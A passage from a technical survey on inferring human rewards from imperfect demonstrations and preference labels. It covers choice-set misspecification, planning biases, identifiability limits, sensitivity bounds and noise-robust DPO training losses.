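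A small set carries the danger that Freedman and colleagues warn about. Suppose the robot generates a single alternative that spills 65%, which is better than this person can manage. The set then includes an option the person lacked and omits the full spill they avoided, so it is in B3. At β = 5, the robot's belief in "upright" falls to 38%. Jonnavittula and Losey's results do not cover this case, because they assume a small set contains only options the person had.

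### Which options can be left out safely?

Choice modelling in economics offers a way to tell harmless omissions from harmful ones. Researchers who study where people choose to live have too many homes to compare, so they fit the model to a sample of them. McFadden showed in 1978 that this works, in the long run and over many choices, if the formula corrects for how the researcher drew the sample:

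$$P(c\mid D)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta r(c)+\ln\pi(D\mid c)\big)}{\sum_{j\in D}\exp\big(\beta r(j)+\ln\pi(D\mid j)\big)}$$

Here $D$ is the reduced set, and $\pi(D\mid j)$ is the probability that the researcher would have drawn $D$ if the person had chosen option $j$. In Guevara's example, the person has ten options, and the researcher keeps the chosen one and two others at random. There are 36 ways to pick two from nine, so π is 1/36 whichever option in $D$ the person chose, and the correction cancels, though it does not cancel in general. *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (Guevara, 2022) corrects an influential survey that treated any subset of the true set as safe.

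This matters for robots that build $C_R$ around a demonstration. Suppose the person could have produced all five spills, and the robot always compares a demonstration with a path that spills 25 percentage points more. For a spill of 75%, $D$ contains 75% and 100%. The robot would not have built this set if the person had spilled 100%, so π(*D* | 100%) is zero. The corrected formula therefore gives the observed choice a probability of one under both reward functions, and belief in "upright" stays at 50%. Without the correction, it rises to 78% at β = 5. The whole increase comes from the robot's assumption that the person could not have done better, which is true of the novice but not of an expert.

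Noisy deformations can avoid this problem. If the noise is symmetric, path A is as likely to produce path B as B is to produce A, so the correction cancels, provided the person could have made both movements. The generators that make inputs sparser or steadier lack this symmetry, because simplifying a simple path does not bring back the complicated one. They are useful when the person is limited, so a designer should have evidence of that before using them.

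### Inferring what the person can do

Recent work on imperfect demonstrators mostly estimates skill without working out which options people had. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) estimates expertise as part of reward inference, and in one set of tests its policies did 30.3% better on average than those from standard IRL. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) gives each demonstrator an overall expertise level between 0 and 1 and each action its own probability of being optimal. These estimates help a robot rely on the better demonstrators, but they help less if everyone uses the same awkward joystick and spills at least 75%, because then no demonstration is good.

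*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory as the coffee study, lets the robot learn actions that nobody demonstrated. Its method trains the robot to imitate people directly instead of inferring a reward function. It treats all the actions within a certain radius of each demonstrated action as ones the person might have meant. It then looks for a simple, consistent policy that stays within those radii.

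A wider radius makes this robot tolerate larger errors, whereas a larger $C_R$ makes a reward-inference robot treat more options as ones the person rejected. But the radius, like $C_R$, can be too large. With data from 20 people on three simulated tasks, performance improved as the radius grew and then declined as the policy became too simple. If the radius is much larger than people's errors, the robot can do worse than one that copies their actions exactly. Sagheb and Losey recommend a radius of about 0.2 for experts and 0.5 for novices, with actions scaled to a maximum size of 1, so the designer still has to judge how skilled the teachers are. The method outperformed three other imitation methods when the same people taught a robot arm to play air hockey.

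*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) describes a helper robot that watches a partner work on tasks with known goals and infers the partner's physical limits, such as how far its joints can turn and how fast they can move. The helper then has to work with the same partner on a new task. The partner is also a robot, and its limits stay fixed. People get tired and improve with practice, so their limits are likely to be harder to infer. But in reward inference, a designer could similarly estimate someone's abilities from tasks with known goals, then use the estimate to build $C_R$ when the goal is unknown.

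Repeated choices can also reveal the options people had. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, recover the joint distribution of choice sets and preferences if there are few possible sets or each person makes enough choices. Nested sets, where each set contains the next smaller one, are one case that qualifies. Skill may often work this way, since an expert can usually do whatever a novice can. They apply their method to breakfast cereal purchases, which provide far more choices than the three to five demonstrations each student gave the robot arm.

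### Setting β and the choice set together

When the assumed set of options is doubtful and can't be checked, a lower β is safer because it limits how far a wrong set can move the robot's belief. In the coffee example with five paths, keeping belief in "upright" above 30% requires a β below 1.7 for one demonstration and below 0.34 for five. A lower β also makes the robot learn more slowly when the set is correct.

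Lowering β protects the user only if the robot behaves differently when it is unsure. If its belief in "upright" is *p*, spilling a fraction *x* has an average reward of (1 − 2*p*)*x*. For any *p* below 50%, this is highest when the robot spills everything. A robot that maximises average reward will therefore empty the cup whether its belief is 38% or 0.7%. To avoid this, the robot needs either a rule for uncertain cases, such as asking the person or leaving the cup where it is, or other evidence that can outweigh the demonstration.

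β does not have to be low everywhere. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts it for individual comparisons, to give less weight to answers that are probably less faithful to what people want. The designer should also check whether anything else in the system acts like β. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, for example, the number of deformed copies of each demonstration affects how much weight the demonstration gets relative to other feedback.

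Shrinking the set is reasonable when there is evidence, independent of the demonstration, that the person could not have produced certain options, such as the interface limits and calibration failures in the checklist above. A demonstration that looks poor is not enough, because the person may have wanted that result. If the set is too large to compute with, it is safer to sample from the options the person had, using a procedure that meets McFadden's condition, than to pick alternatives by hand.

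When a few levels of ability are plausible and the conclusion depends on which one is right, the robot should keep probabilities over several sets and average the likelihood of the choice over them. Suppose the robot gives equal prior probability to the set with two spills and the set with five, whichever reward function is true. After a spill of 75%, its belief in "upright" is 51% at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 86% at β = 10. Raising β now helps, because it makes a spill of 75% very unlikely for an able person who wants the cup upright. At β = 5, the probability of the two-spill set also rises from 50% to 82%, so the robot learns about the person's ability as well as their goal.

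The result depends on the prior. If the two-spill set has a prior probability of only 10%, belief in "upright" at β = 5 is 31%. The designer should fix the candidate sets before seeing the demonstration, because a set that contains only the observed choice gives that choice probability 1 under every reward function. Including such a set always shifts probability towards the explanation that the person had no alternative.

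If there is no good basis for a prior, the robot can keep every reward function that fits the person's choices under some plausible set of options. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) assume only that each person had at least a certain number of options. They applied this to car insurance deductibles and found that the purchases could be explained only if more than three in four households had chosen from a limited set. Once they allowed for limited sets, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data.

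In the coffee example without noise, suppose five spills are possible and the person could choose from at least two of them. Someone who wants the cup upright might then spill as much as 75%, because their only other option could have been 100%. A spill of 75% is therefore compatible with both reward functions, and the robot should ask. If the designer assumes at least three options, someone who wants the cup upright could spill at most 50%. If the person actually had only two, the robot would wrongly rule out "upright" after a spill of 75%. Even this cautious method therefore fails if the designer overestimates how many options the person had.

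## Testing the noise model against systematic biases

Like errors in the assumed choice set, biases in how people plan can make a system more confident in the wrong answer as it sees more data. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, each cigarette is further evidence that this person wants to smoke. A designer therefore needs to know which errors are safe to treat as noise and which are systematic biases that the model must include.

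### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans and colleagues infer preferences, false beliefs and inconsistent planning together. The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value.

Suppose *k* = 1, a donut shop worth 6 is four steps away, and a vegetarian café worth 9 is six steps away. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 9/7 = 1.29 and the donut shop 6/5 = 1.20, so the person sets off for the café. Three steps later, the donut shop has a discounted value of 3 and the café 2.25, so the person goes into the donut shop. In Evans and colleagues' terms, a Naive person does not foresee this switch, while a Sophisticated person does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

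Each hypothesis in the method combines a utility function, beliefs about which places are open, a type of discounting (none, Naive or Sophisticated), a value of *k* and a noise level. The method computes a posterior over these combinations from the observed route. In one example, a walker ate donuts on two occasions out of three, yet the method gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. Without hyperbolic discounting, it inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the café visit to noise. But 59% is barely better than even, and the figure rises as the designer assigns less prior probability to very noisy walkers.

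Joint inference also shows that different explanations can fit the same behavior. A walker who takes a long way round the donut shop may be avoiding temptation, or may want noodles and not know that the noodle shop is closed.

Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations for such routes, and they rated temptation highest. The participants had seen two earlier trips to the café and knew that the walker had accurate beliefs. Like the gem game of Alanqary and colleagues, this experiment measures agreement with human observers, who could share the model's mistakes.

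### Biases as changes to the planning equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, cover a wider range of biases by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state *s* to a perfect planner:

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

For each action *a*, the planner adds the immediate reward *r* to the discounted value of the next state *s*′, and averages this sum over the states that could follow. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

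| Part that changes | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise |
| The probabilities *P* | Optimism, pessimism, or an illusion of control over chance events |
| The reward *r* | Losses count for more than equal gains |
| The sum of present and future reward | Only the most intense moment counts |
| γ, or the number of steps ahead | Myopia, or short-sightedness |

The researchers simulated people with each bias in 20 small random environments and used a system to infer which of 64 reward functions each simulated person had. When the system knew the bias and its strength, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which behaviour revealed more about the reward function than perfectly rational behaviour did.

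A driving simulation shows how this can happen. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferred speed. Those who planned three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they overtook by going off the road. Given four candidate reward functions, the system typically gave the true one a probability of 25% for drivers who planned seven steps ahead, no better than guessing, and 50% for those who planned three.

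This advantage disappears if the system has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues made it assume Boltzmann noise with β = 10, the loss of accuracy was much larger than any difference between the biases. In some cases the posterior was worse than the prior, so the system would have done better to ignore the behaviour. But in many cases the system did better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or one form of myopia when the human had another.

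Suppose a nearby reward is worth 2, and a distant one is equally likely to be worth 4 or 1. A myopic person who cannot see that far takes the nearby reward either way, so the choice is no evidence of what the distant one is worth. But a system that sees this choice and assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 10 becomes almost certain that the distant reward is worth only 1.

The high β is part of the problem. If the designer had calibrated β on tasks in which the distant reward was worth 4 half the time and 1 the other half, this person would have chosen correctly only half the time, and their mistakes would have lost more reward than their correct choices gained. The best non-negative β would then be zero, and the system would rightly learn nothing from the person's choices.

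In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, calibrating β helped with myopic people but not with optimistic ones. One possible reason is that myopic people often miss large rewards, which lowers their fitted β. Optimistic people still head for worthwhile rewards and err mainly by taking too many risks, so their fitted β may stay high enough for the system to treat the risks as deliberate.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the bias

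In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a system can't identify a person's bias from behaviour alone, even if it knows what the person would do in every situation.

They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. The system knows only the behaviour π, so all it can require is that *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward function can meet this requirement, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces π. Some of the pairs that fit are absurd:

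| Planner | Reward function | What a robot maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Avoid doing what the person does |
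| The real planner, after reversing the sign of its input | The real reward function with its sign reversed | What the person least wants |

In the last row, the two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is exactly the same as the real person's.

Preferring the simplest theory, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Every pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce π, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The first three pairs add only a few instructions to that program, so their complexity is close to the minimum. The fourth is about as complex as the true pair.

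They also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the first three, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. All such comparisons depend on the programming language. But the reversed pair is enough to show that simplicity cannot identify the reward function.

Anyone who infers a reward function therefore has to assume something about the person's planning that can't be learned from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. The Boltzmann-rational model with a positive β is one example. It excludes the last two rows of the table because it makes better options more likely, but it assumes that the person is trying to do well and mostly succeeding.

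### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong an assumed model of human choice can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. They suppose that the system has the person's exact choice probabilities in every situation and finds a reward function that reproduces them under its model. The model is robust to an error if every reward function the system could find this way is equivalent to the true one. Under one definition, two reward functions are equivalent if they make the same courses of action optimal.

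By that standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates any error that leaves the best action the most probable one in every situation, with ties only between equally good actions. This is because it always treats the most probable action as the best. Whether the best action remains the most probable is the most useful dividing line between noise and bias. The model tolerates random slips, and inattention that only brings choices closer to chance. It doesn't tolerate giving in at the donut shop, because the person's most probable action there is the wrong one, or favouring long chatbot answers so much that a rater usually rejects a better short one.

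The optimality model assumes that people never err. It treats every action a person might take as optimal and every other action as inferior, so any mistake the person might make, however unlikely, changes the inferred set of best actions.

The guarantee for the Boltzmann model has two limits. First, it covers only which course of action is best, not how the others rank. A wrong β is the only error that leaves the whole ranking correct. Second, the model must be able to reproduce the person's choice probabilities exactly. Xing's example of uneven attention violates this condition, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranked the options wrongly even though the majority chose the better option in every comparison.

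A wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions do is more serious. Skalse and Abate show that the optimality and Boltzmann models are not robust to either error. Neither is maximum causal entropy, a close relative of the Boltzmann model in which the person gets a bonus for acting unpredictably.

A robot on a slippery grid provides an example of wrong dynamics. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both give an average reward of 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid that is not slippery, the first rewards moving right and the second penalises it. A system that is wrong about how slippery the grid was can't reliably infer from the behaviour which way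 the person wanted to go.

### Can a small error in the model do large damage?

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, by Skalse and Abate (2024), measures how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one. On their scale, 0 means two reward functions rank all behaviour identically, 1 means they rank it in opposite order, and 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated. For the standard models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more.

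Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assumed choice probabilities match the real ones and grows as they differ more.

The paper's first result is that when actions are continuous, as with a joystick, an arbitrarily small divergence between the assumed model and the person's actual behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person who, under a reward function that is unlikely according to the assumed model, strongly favours exactly the actions in the dataset. The favoured ranges of actions are so narrow that the divergence hardly changes. A real person would have this bias only by an unlikely coincidence.

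Their second result rules out such cases and gives a bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The inferred reward parameters are $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones are $\theta^*$. The divergence is between the person's real choice probabilities, $\pi^*$, and the assumed ones, $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values, and it must be above zero for the bound to hold.

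With plenty of data, no model fits a person's choices better on average than their real choice probabilities do. At the true parameters, the assumed model fits worse than those probabilities by exactly the divergence, so the best-fitting parameters can improve on the true ones by at most that amount. The fit worsens at some minimum rate as parameters move away from the best-fitting ones, so the true parameters must be close to them.

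The constant can make the bound weak. For two options whose rewards differ by θ, with β = 1, 2/*c* is about 10 if θ can range from −1 to 1, and about 300 if it can range from −5 to 5. The bounds for particular biases can be weaker still. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a real one of 0.98, the formula that Hong and colleagues derive for myopia guarantees only that the divergence is below 500. By comparison, the divergence between someone who always takes the same action and a model that picks among five at random is only 1.6.

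Their experiments are more informative. In gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the reward error grew steadily with the divergence. They also trained a network to imitate ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. The error was bound to shrink by the end, because the imitation also served as the true human policy, but it shrank without the sudden jumps that were possible along the way.

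The two groups reach different conclusions because they measure different things. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination for a reward of 0, or take a detour whose first leg has a reward of −0.905 and whose second leg has a reward of 1. The person plans with a discount factor of 0.90, so the detour is worth −0.905 + 0.90 = −0.005 to them. The system assumes a discount factor of 0.91.

If the designer already knows that the second leg has a reward of 1, the system infers a reward of −0.915 for the first. The error is 0.01, which is small by Hong and colleagues' measure. But the person may be mildly myopic and might endorse a discount factor of 0.91 on reflection. In that case, the detour is worth +0.005, and the system recommends the wrong route. Skalse and Abate rescale reward functions before comparing them, so this reversal counts as a large error if nothing else is at stake.

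If the designer doesn't know the reward for the second leg, much less accurate reward functions fit the same behaviour. One gives the first leg a reward of 909.995 and the second a reward of −1,000. At the person's discount factor, this makes the detour worth about +10 instead of −0.005. Hong and colleagues exclude such reward functions by bounding the rewards and assuming that only one reward function fits best, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. A designer can reduce the risk of such errors by limiting the size of rewards, using few features and fixing any values known independently, as long as the true reward function satisfies those restrictions.

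### Learning the bias from data

Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not rule out learning a person's bias if the designer adds assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the reward function is known for some of the tasks, as in calibration, or that the person is close to optimal.

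Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each action. When some rewards are known, the method has two steps:

1. Train the network on the tasks with known rewards until it reproduces what the person did.
2. Keep the network fixed and, for each new task, adjust the reward function until the network's output matches the person's behaviour.

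When no rewards are known, the method learns the planner and the rewards together while keeping the planner close to optimal. Without that constraint, it could learn the negated rewards and a planner that minimizes them.

The researchers simulated people who were myopic, over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead, or subject to Naive or Sophisticated hyperbolic discounting. Learning the planner could produce better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated planning, and its errors hurt reward inference more than learning the bias helped, even when some rewards were known. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Shah and colleagues expect their method to improve with better neural planners, so the result reflects the limits of 2019 networks more than a flaw in the idea. The assumption that people plan the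 same way across tasks may be harder to fix, since the researchers acknowledge that people's biases probably vary by task.

### People who are still learning

Some errors become less common during observation because the person is still learning. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers, so their early choices are weak evidence of their taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what a system can infer when it sees only the learner's actions, while the learner also sees the reward of each one.

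The first type of learner is "no-regret", meaning that the average reward lost per step, compared with always taking the best action, falls towards zero. This makes the best action easy to find, because the system can predict that it is the learner's latest action. If the learner loses a total of *f*(*T*) over *T* steps, a system that acts on these predictions loses at most 1 + *f*(*T*). But the system can't learn how much better the best action is than the others. For example, a viewer who settles on thrillers would behave the same way whether they found comedies almost as good or unbearable.

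The second type of learner chooses with Boltzmann noise, using reward estimates that become accurate over time. The noise keeps the learner trying inferior options, so the system can recover the size of every reward from how often the learner takes each action. To do this, the system needs to know β and the sum of all the rewards. It needs the sum because adding the same constant to every reward would not change the learner's choice probabilities.

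Early choices distort this estimate less as the number of choices grows. Suppose one option is better by one unit and β = 1. The learner picks at random for the first 100 choices, then picks the better option 73% of the time. The estimated gap is 0.89 after 1,000 choices and 0.99 after 10,000. A designer who knew when the learning had stopped could remove the distortion immediately by dropping the first 100 choices.

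Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this approach works when the measure is the largest error in any reward. They conjecture, but do not prove, corresponding results for matching the learner's final behaviour or best action. Neither the proof nor the conjectures cover biases that persist. The smoker who never manages to quit, for example, keeps losing reward at the same rate and so is not a no-regret learner.

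### Tests to run

On tasks with a known reward function, researchers can test for systematic bias by checking whether people choose the best option most often in each kind of situation. Suppose a person faces 20 choices between a nearby reward and a better but more distant one, and takes the nearby one 15 times. Under a Boltzmann model with β ≥ 0, the worse option is never more likely than the better one, so the chance of at least 15 such errors is at most about 2%. Overall accuracy could hide this bias if most of the other tasks are easy.

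A designer can test the noise model by predicting choices in a new kind of situation. If the designer instead holds out choices at random, the same bias will be in both parts of the data, and a reward function that has absorbed it will still predict well. For example, a model that infers that a smoker loves cigarettes will correctly predict the next one. The designer can learn more by fitting the model to short tasks and predicting long ones, or by fitting it to safe choices and predicting risky ones. Even then, success does not prove that the reward function is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of planner and reward function all predict the same behaviour.

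The designer can test the whole system on simulated people with known biases, such as those produced by the changes to the Bellman equation above, and on simulated people who improve partway through. For each bias, the designer increases its strength until acting on the inferred reward function does worse than acting on the prior. If that happens at a strength that real people plausibly have, the system needs a model of that bias. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the simulation contains only biases that somebody thought of.

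**Refit the same choices under rival models.** Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, did this for comparisons of short clips. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. The rival assumes that they prefer the clip with less regret, which here means the reward lost through poor decisions. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

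$$V^*(\text{start})-\big[\text{reward during the clip}+V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where *V*\* is the value of a state to someone who acts optimally from then on. Suppose each step costs 1 and both clips start five steps from the goal. One clip moves two steps closer and the other moves two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the rival predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first. In a gridworld, the regret model predicted real people's preferences better, and the reward functions it inferred led to behaviour that served people's interests better.

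If the competing models all lead to the same action, the designer can go ahead without knowing which bias is at work. If they don't, the designer should look for a choice on which the models make different predictions. In the donut example, the designer could have the person choose between the same two meals one day ahead. Someone who gives in to temptation at the door would then choose the café, while someone who really prefers donuts would still choose donuts.

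## Training on labels that may be wrong

A designer who finds errors in a set of comparisons often can't collect new comparisons, but can still change how the system trains on the existing ones. The standard training rule treats every label as correct. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reversed 10% of the labels in one dataset, and the trained language model's win rate against the model it started from fell from 87% to 34%.

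Researchers developed most of the alternative losses for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO scores each answer by dividing the trained model's probability of writing it by the starting model's, then multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. DPO papers call the constant β, but here β is always the rationality coefficient. The same losses work for ordinary reward models. In both cases, let the margin *m* be the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other, and let ℓ(*m*) = −log σ(*m*) be the standard loss.

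### Random flips at a known rate

Suppose every label has the same probability ε of pointing the wrong way. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two losses for this case, label smoothing and their own unbiased correction:

$$\text{smoothing: } (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m) \qquad\quad \text{correction: } \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

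At a flip rate of 20%, smoothing weights the recorded label by 0.8 and its reverse by 0.2. The correction weights them by 1.33 and −0.33.

The negative weight cancels the effect of flipped labels on average. A label is correct 80% of the time and contributes 1.33ℓ(*m*) − 0.33ℓ(−*m*). The other 20% of the time, it is flipped and contributes 1.33ℓ(−*m*) − 0.33ℓ(*m*). In the average, the ℓ(−*m*) terms cancel and ℓ(*m*) has a weight of exactly 1, as it would if no labels were flipped.

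Smoothing moves the scores in the opposite direction from the correction. Suppose 73% of people prefer one answer, and flips reduce its share of the labels to 64%. With many labels on the pair, plain training reproduces 64%, the correction recovers 73%, and smoothing gives 58%. All three rank the preferred answer first, but the flips narrow the gap between the two answers and smoothing narrows it further.

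Smoothing has the advantage of limiting overconfidence. Many datasets have only one label per pair, and plain training can always reduce its loss on such a pair by widening the margin. With smoothing, widening the margin stops reducing the loss once the predicted probability reaches 80%, which is a margin of 1.39. The correction makes overconfidence worse, because its loss on a single label falls towards minus infinity as the margin grows, even if the label is wrong. The same happens on any pair where more than 80% of the labels agree. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proofs by limiting the size of the model's parameters, and an implementation needs a similar limit.

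A third option is to put the flips into the likelihood:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This is the slip model from earlier in another form, since a rater who answers at random 40% of the time has a flip rate of 20%. If ε is right, this loss also recovers the 73% with enough labels. Chowdhury and colleagues object that its average differs from the loss on clean labels, but the two don't need to be equal for this recovery. On a single label, the loss never falls below 0.22.

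The losses also differ in how they respond to a label that contradicts the current scores. Each training step widens the margin in proportion to a weight, which depends on the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded label. At ε = 20%, the weights are:

| Model's probability for the recorded label | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Smoothing | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
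| Correction | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The correction gives the most weight to surprising labels, whereas the flip likelihood mostly discounts them. Discounting them is sensible once the scores are good, but early in training they may be correct.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the first two losses on film reviews, using 10,000 pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier, with 40% of the labels reversed. Plain DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, smoothing 0.83 and the correction 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model, the figures were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94, so smoothing helped there. On real dialogue data with an unknown flip rate, they tried rates from 10% to 40% and chose 10%, which worked best for the correction. One model's win rate improved by 51% with the correction, 46% with plain DPO and 39% with smoothing. This comparison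 favours the correction because smoothing used the same rate, which was tuned for the correction.

Flipped labels destroy information that even a perfect correction can't restore. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, a flip rate of ε increases the number of labels required by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

The designer also has to know ε, which is hard to estimate from comparisons alone. *REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels. For an annotator whose true reliability was 0.9, its estimates were between 0.81 and 0.99 on four datasets with more than two possible answers, but only 0.28 on a dataset with two. Catch trials give a better estimate of ε, if the designer included any.

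### Error rates that depend on the pair

Labelers probably make more mistakes on long or difficult answers than on short ones, so a single flip rate may be wrong for most pairs. Xu and colleagues use the flip likelihood but let the flip rate ε vary between pairs. They predict ε with a logistic regression on the lengths of the two answers, how improbable the answers are under the language model, and the current margin. They alternate between training this regression and training the language model.

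They tested the method by reversing labels in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. Accuracy is the percentage of clean test pairs that the trained one-billion-parameter model ranks correctly.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68 | 59 | 52 | 64 |
| Smoothing | 67 | 59 | 54 | 67 |
| Correction | 70 | 62 | 48 | 58 |
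| Flip rate varies by pair | 73 | 70 | 71 | 70 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the correction did worse than chance and worse than no correction, so it is risky when errors are concentrated in certain kinds of pair. Win rates differed much less than accuracy did. Plain DPO had almost lost the ability to rank answers, yet its answers won nearly as often as after training on the original labels (67%).

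The test favoured the new method because the learner had to find a fixed rule of a form it already assumed, whereas real mistakes may not follow any such rule. Xu and colleagues flipped a label whenever the output of their own logistic model exceeded 0.8. The learner had only the length features to work with, which made the task somewhat harder.

When the estimated ε exceeds 50%, the method reverses the label. This can correct a group of pairs that most raters got wrong, but it can also reverse choices that people meant. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges to the right answer only if the preference model is already accurate. Without that assumption, the same votes could mean either that most of the labels are wrong or that people like the chosen answers.

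The method also can't represent a general preference for longer answers. Its length features are the average length and the size of the difference, so the estimated ε is the same whether the rater picked the longer answer or the shorter one.

### Preparing for the worst case

If the designer doesn't know the flip rate, another approach is to choose a range of possible vote shares and train against the least favourable one. This is distributionally robust training. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the share *q* of votes for one answer and allow the true share to be anywhere between

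$$q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)} \quad\text{and}\quad q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

where ρ sets how cautious the method is. Training uses whichever end fits the current scores worse. At ρ = 0.1, a vote of 70% becomes a range of 55% to 85%, so a model that already favours the winner trains towards 55%. A vote of 60% has a range that includes 50%, and the best response is to give both answers the same score. The method treats every pair with a majority below about 65% as a tie.

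With a single label per pair, *q* is 0 or 1, the range has no width, and the method reduces to plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first.

They tested the method on UltraFeedback, taking vote shares from a reward model and mixing them with varying amounts of the opposite preference. The table gives the percentage of generated answers that the reward model scored above the dataset's preferred answer.

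| Share of opposite preference | Plain DPO | ρ = 0.008 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8 | 32.6 | 27.2 |
| 30% | 28.2 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| 60% | 21.8 | 22.0 | 24.1 |

The paper reports that its method beats the alternatives on this measure at every noise level, but its figures show plain DPO ahead at 30% noise. The most cautious setting helped only at 60% noise, where most labels were wrong and a method could do better just by learning less from them.

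A second test, on allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme, is hard to interpret. Without noise, plain DPO won 55% of comparisons and the robust method won 35%. With 30% noise, plain DPO fell to 45% while the robust method rose to 64%. Noise should not nearly double a method's win rate, so the evaluation was probably unreliable.

Some worst-case methods protect against problems other than wrong labels. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) prepares for users whose prompts differ from those in the training data. *TPO* (2026) covers labels, prompts and the mix of groups in the data. It protects against wrong labels with a penalty on the margin that stops it from growing without limit. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the earlier correction requires knowing ε. Worst-case training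 replaces ε with the width of the range, which the designer still has to choose.

### Filtering out doubtful labels

Filtering removes labels that seem wrong, or gives them less weight. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct, weights the label by that probability in training, then updates its estimate of each annotator's reliability and repeats.

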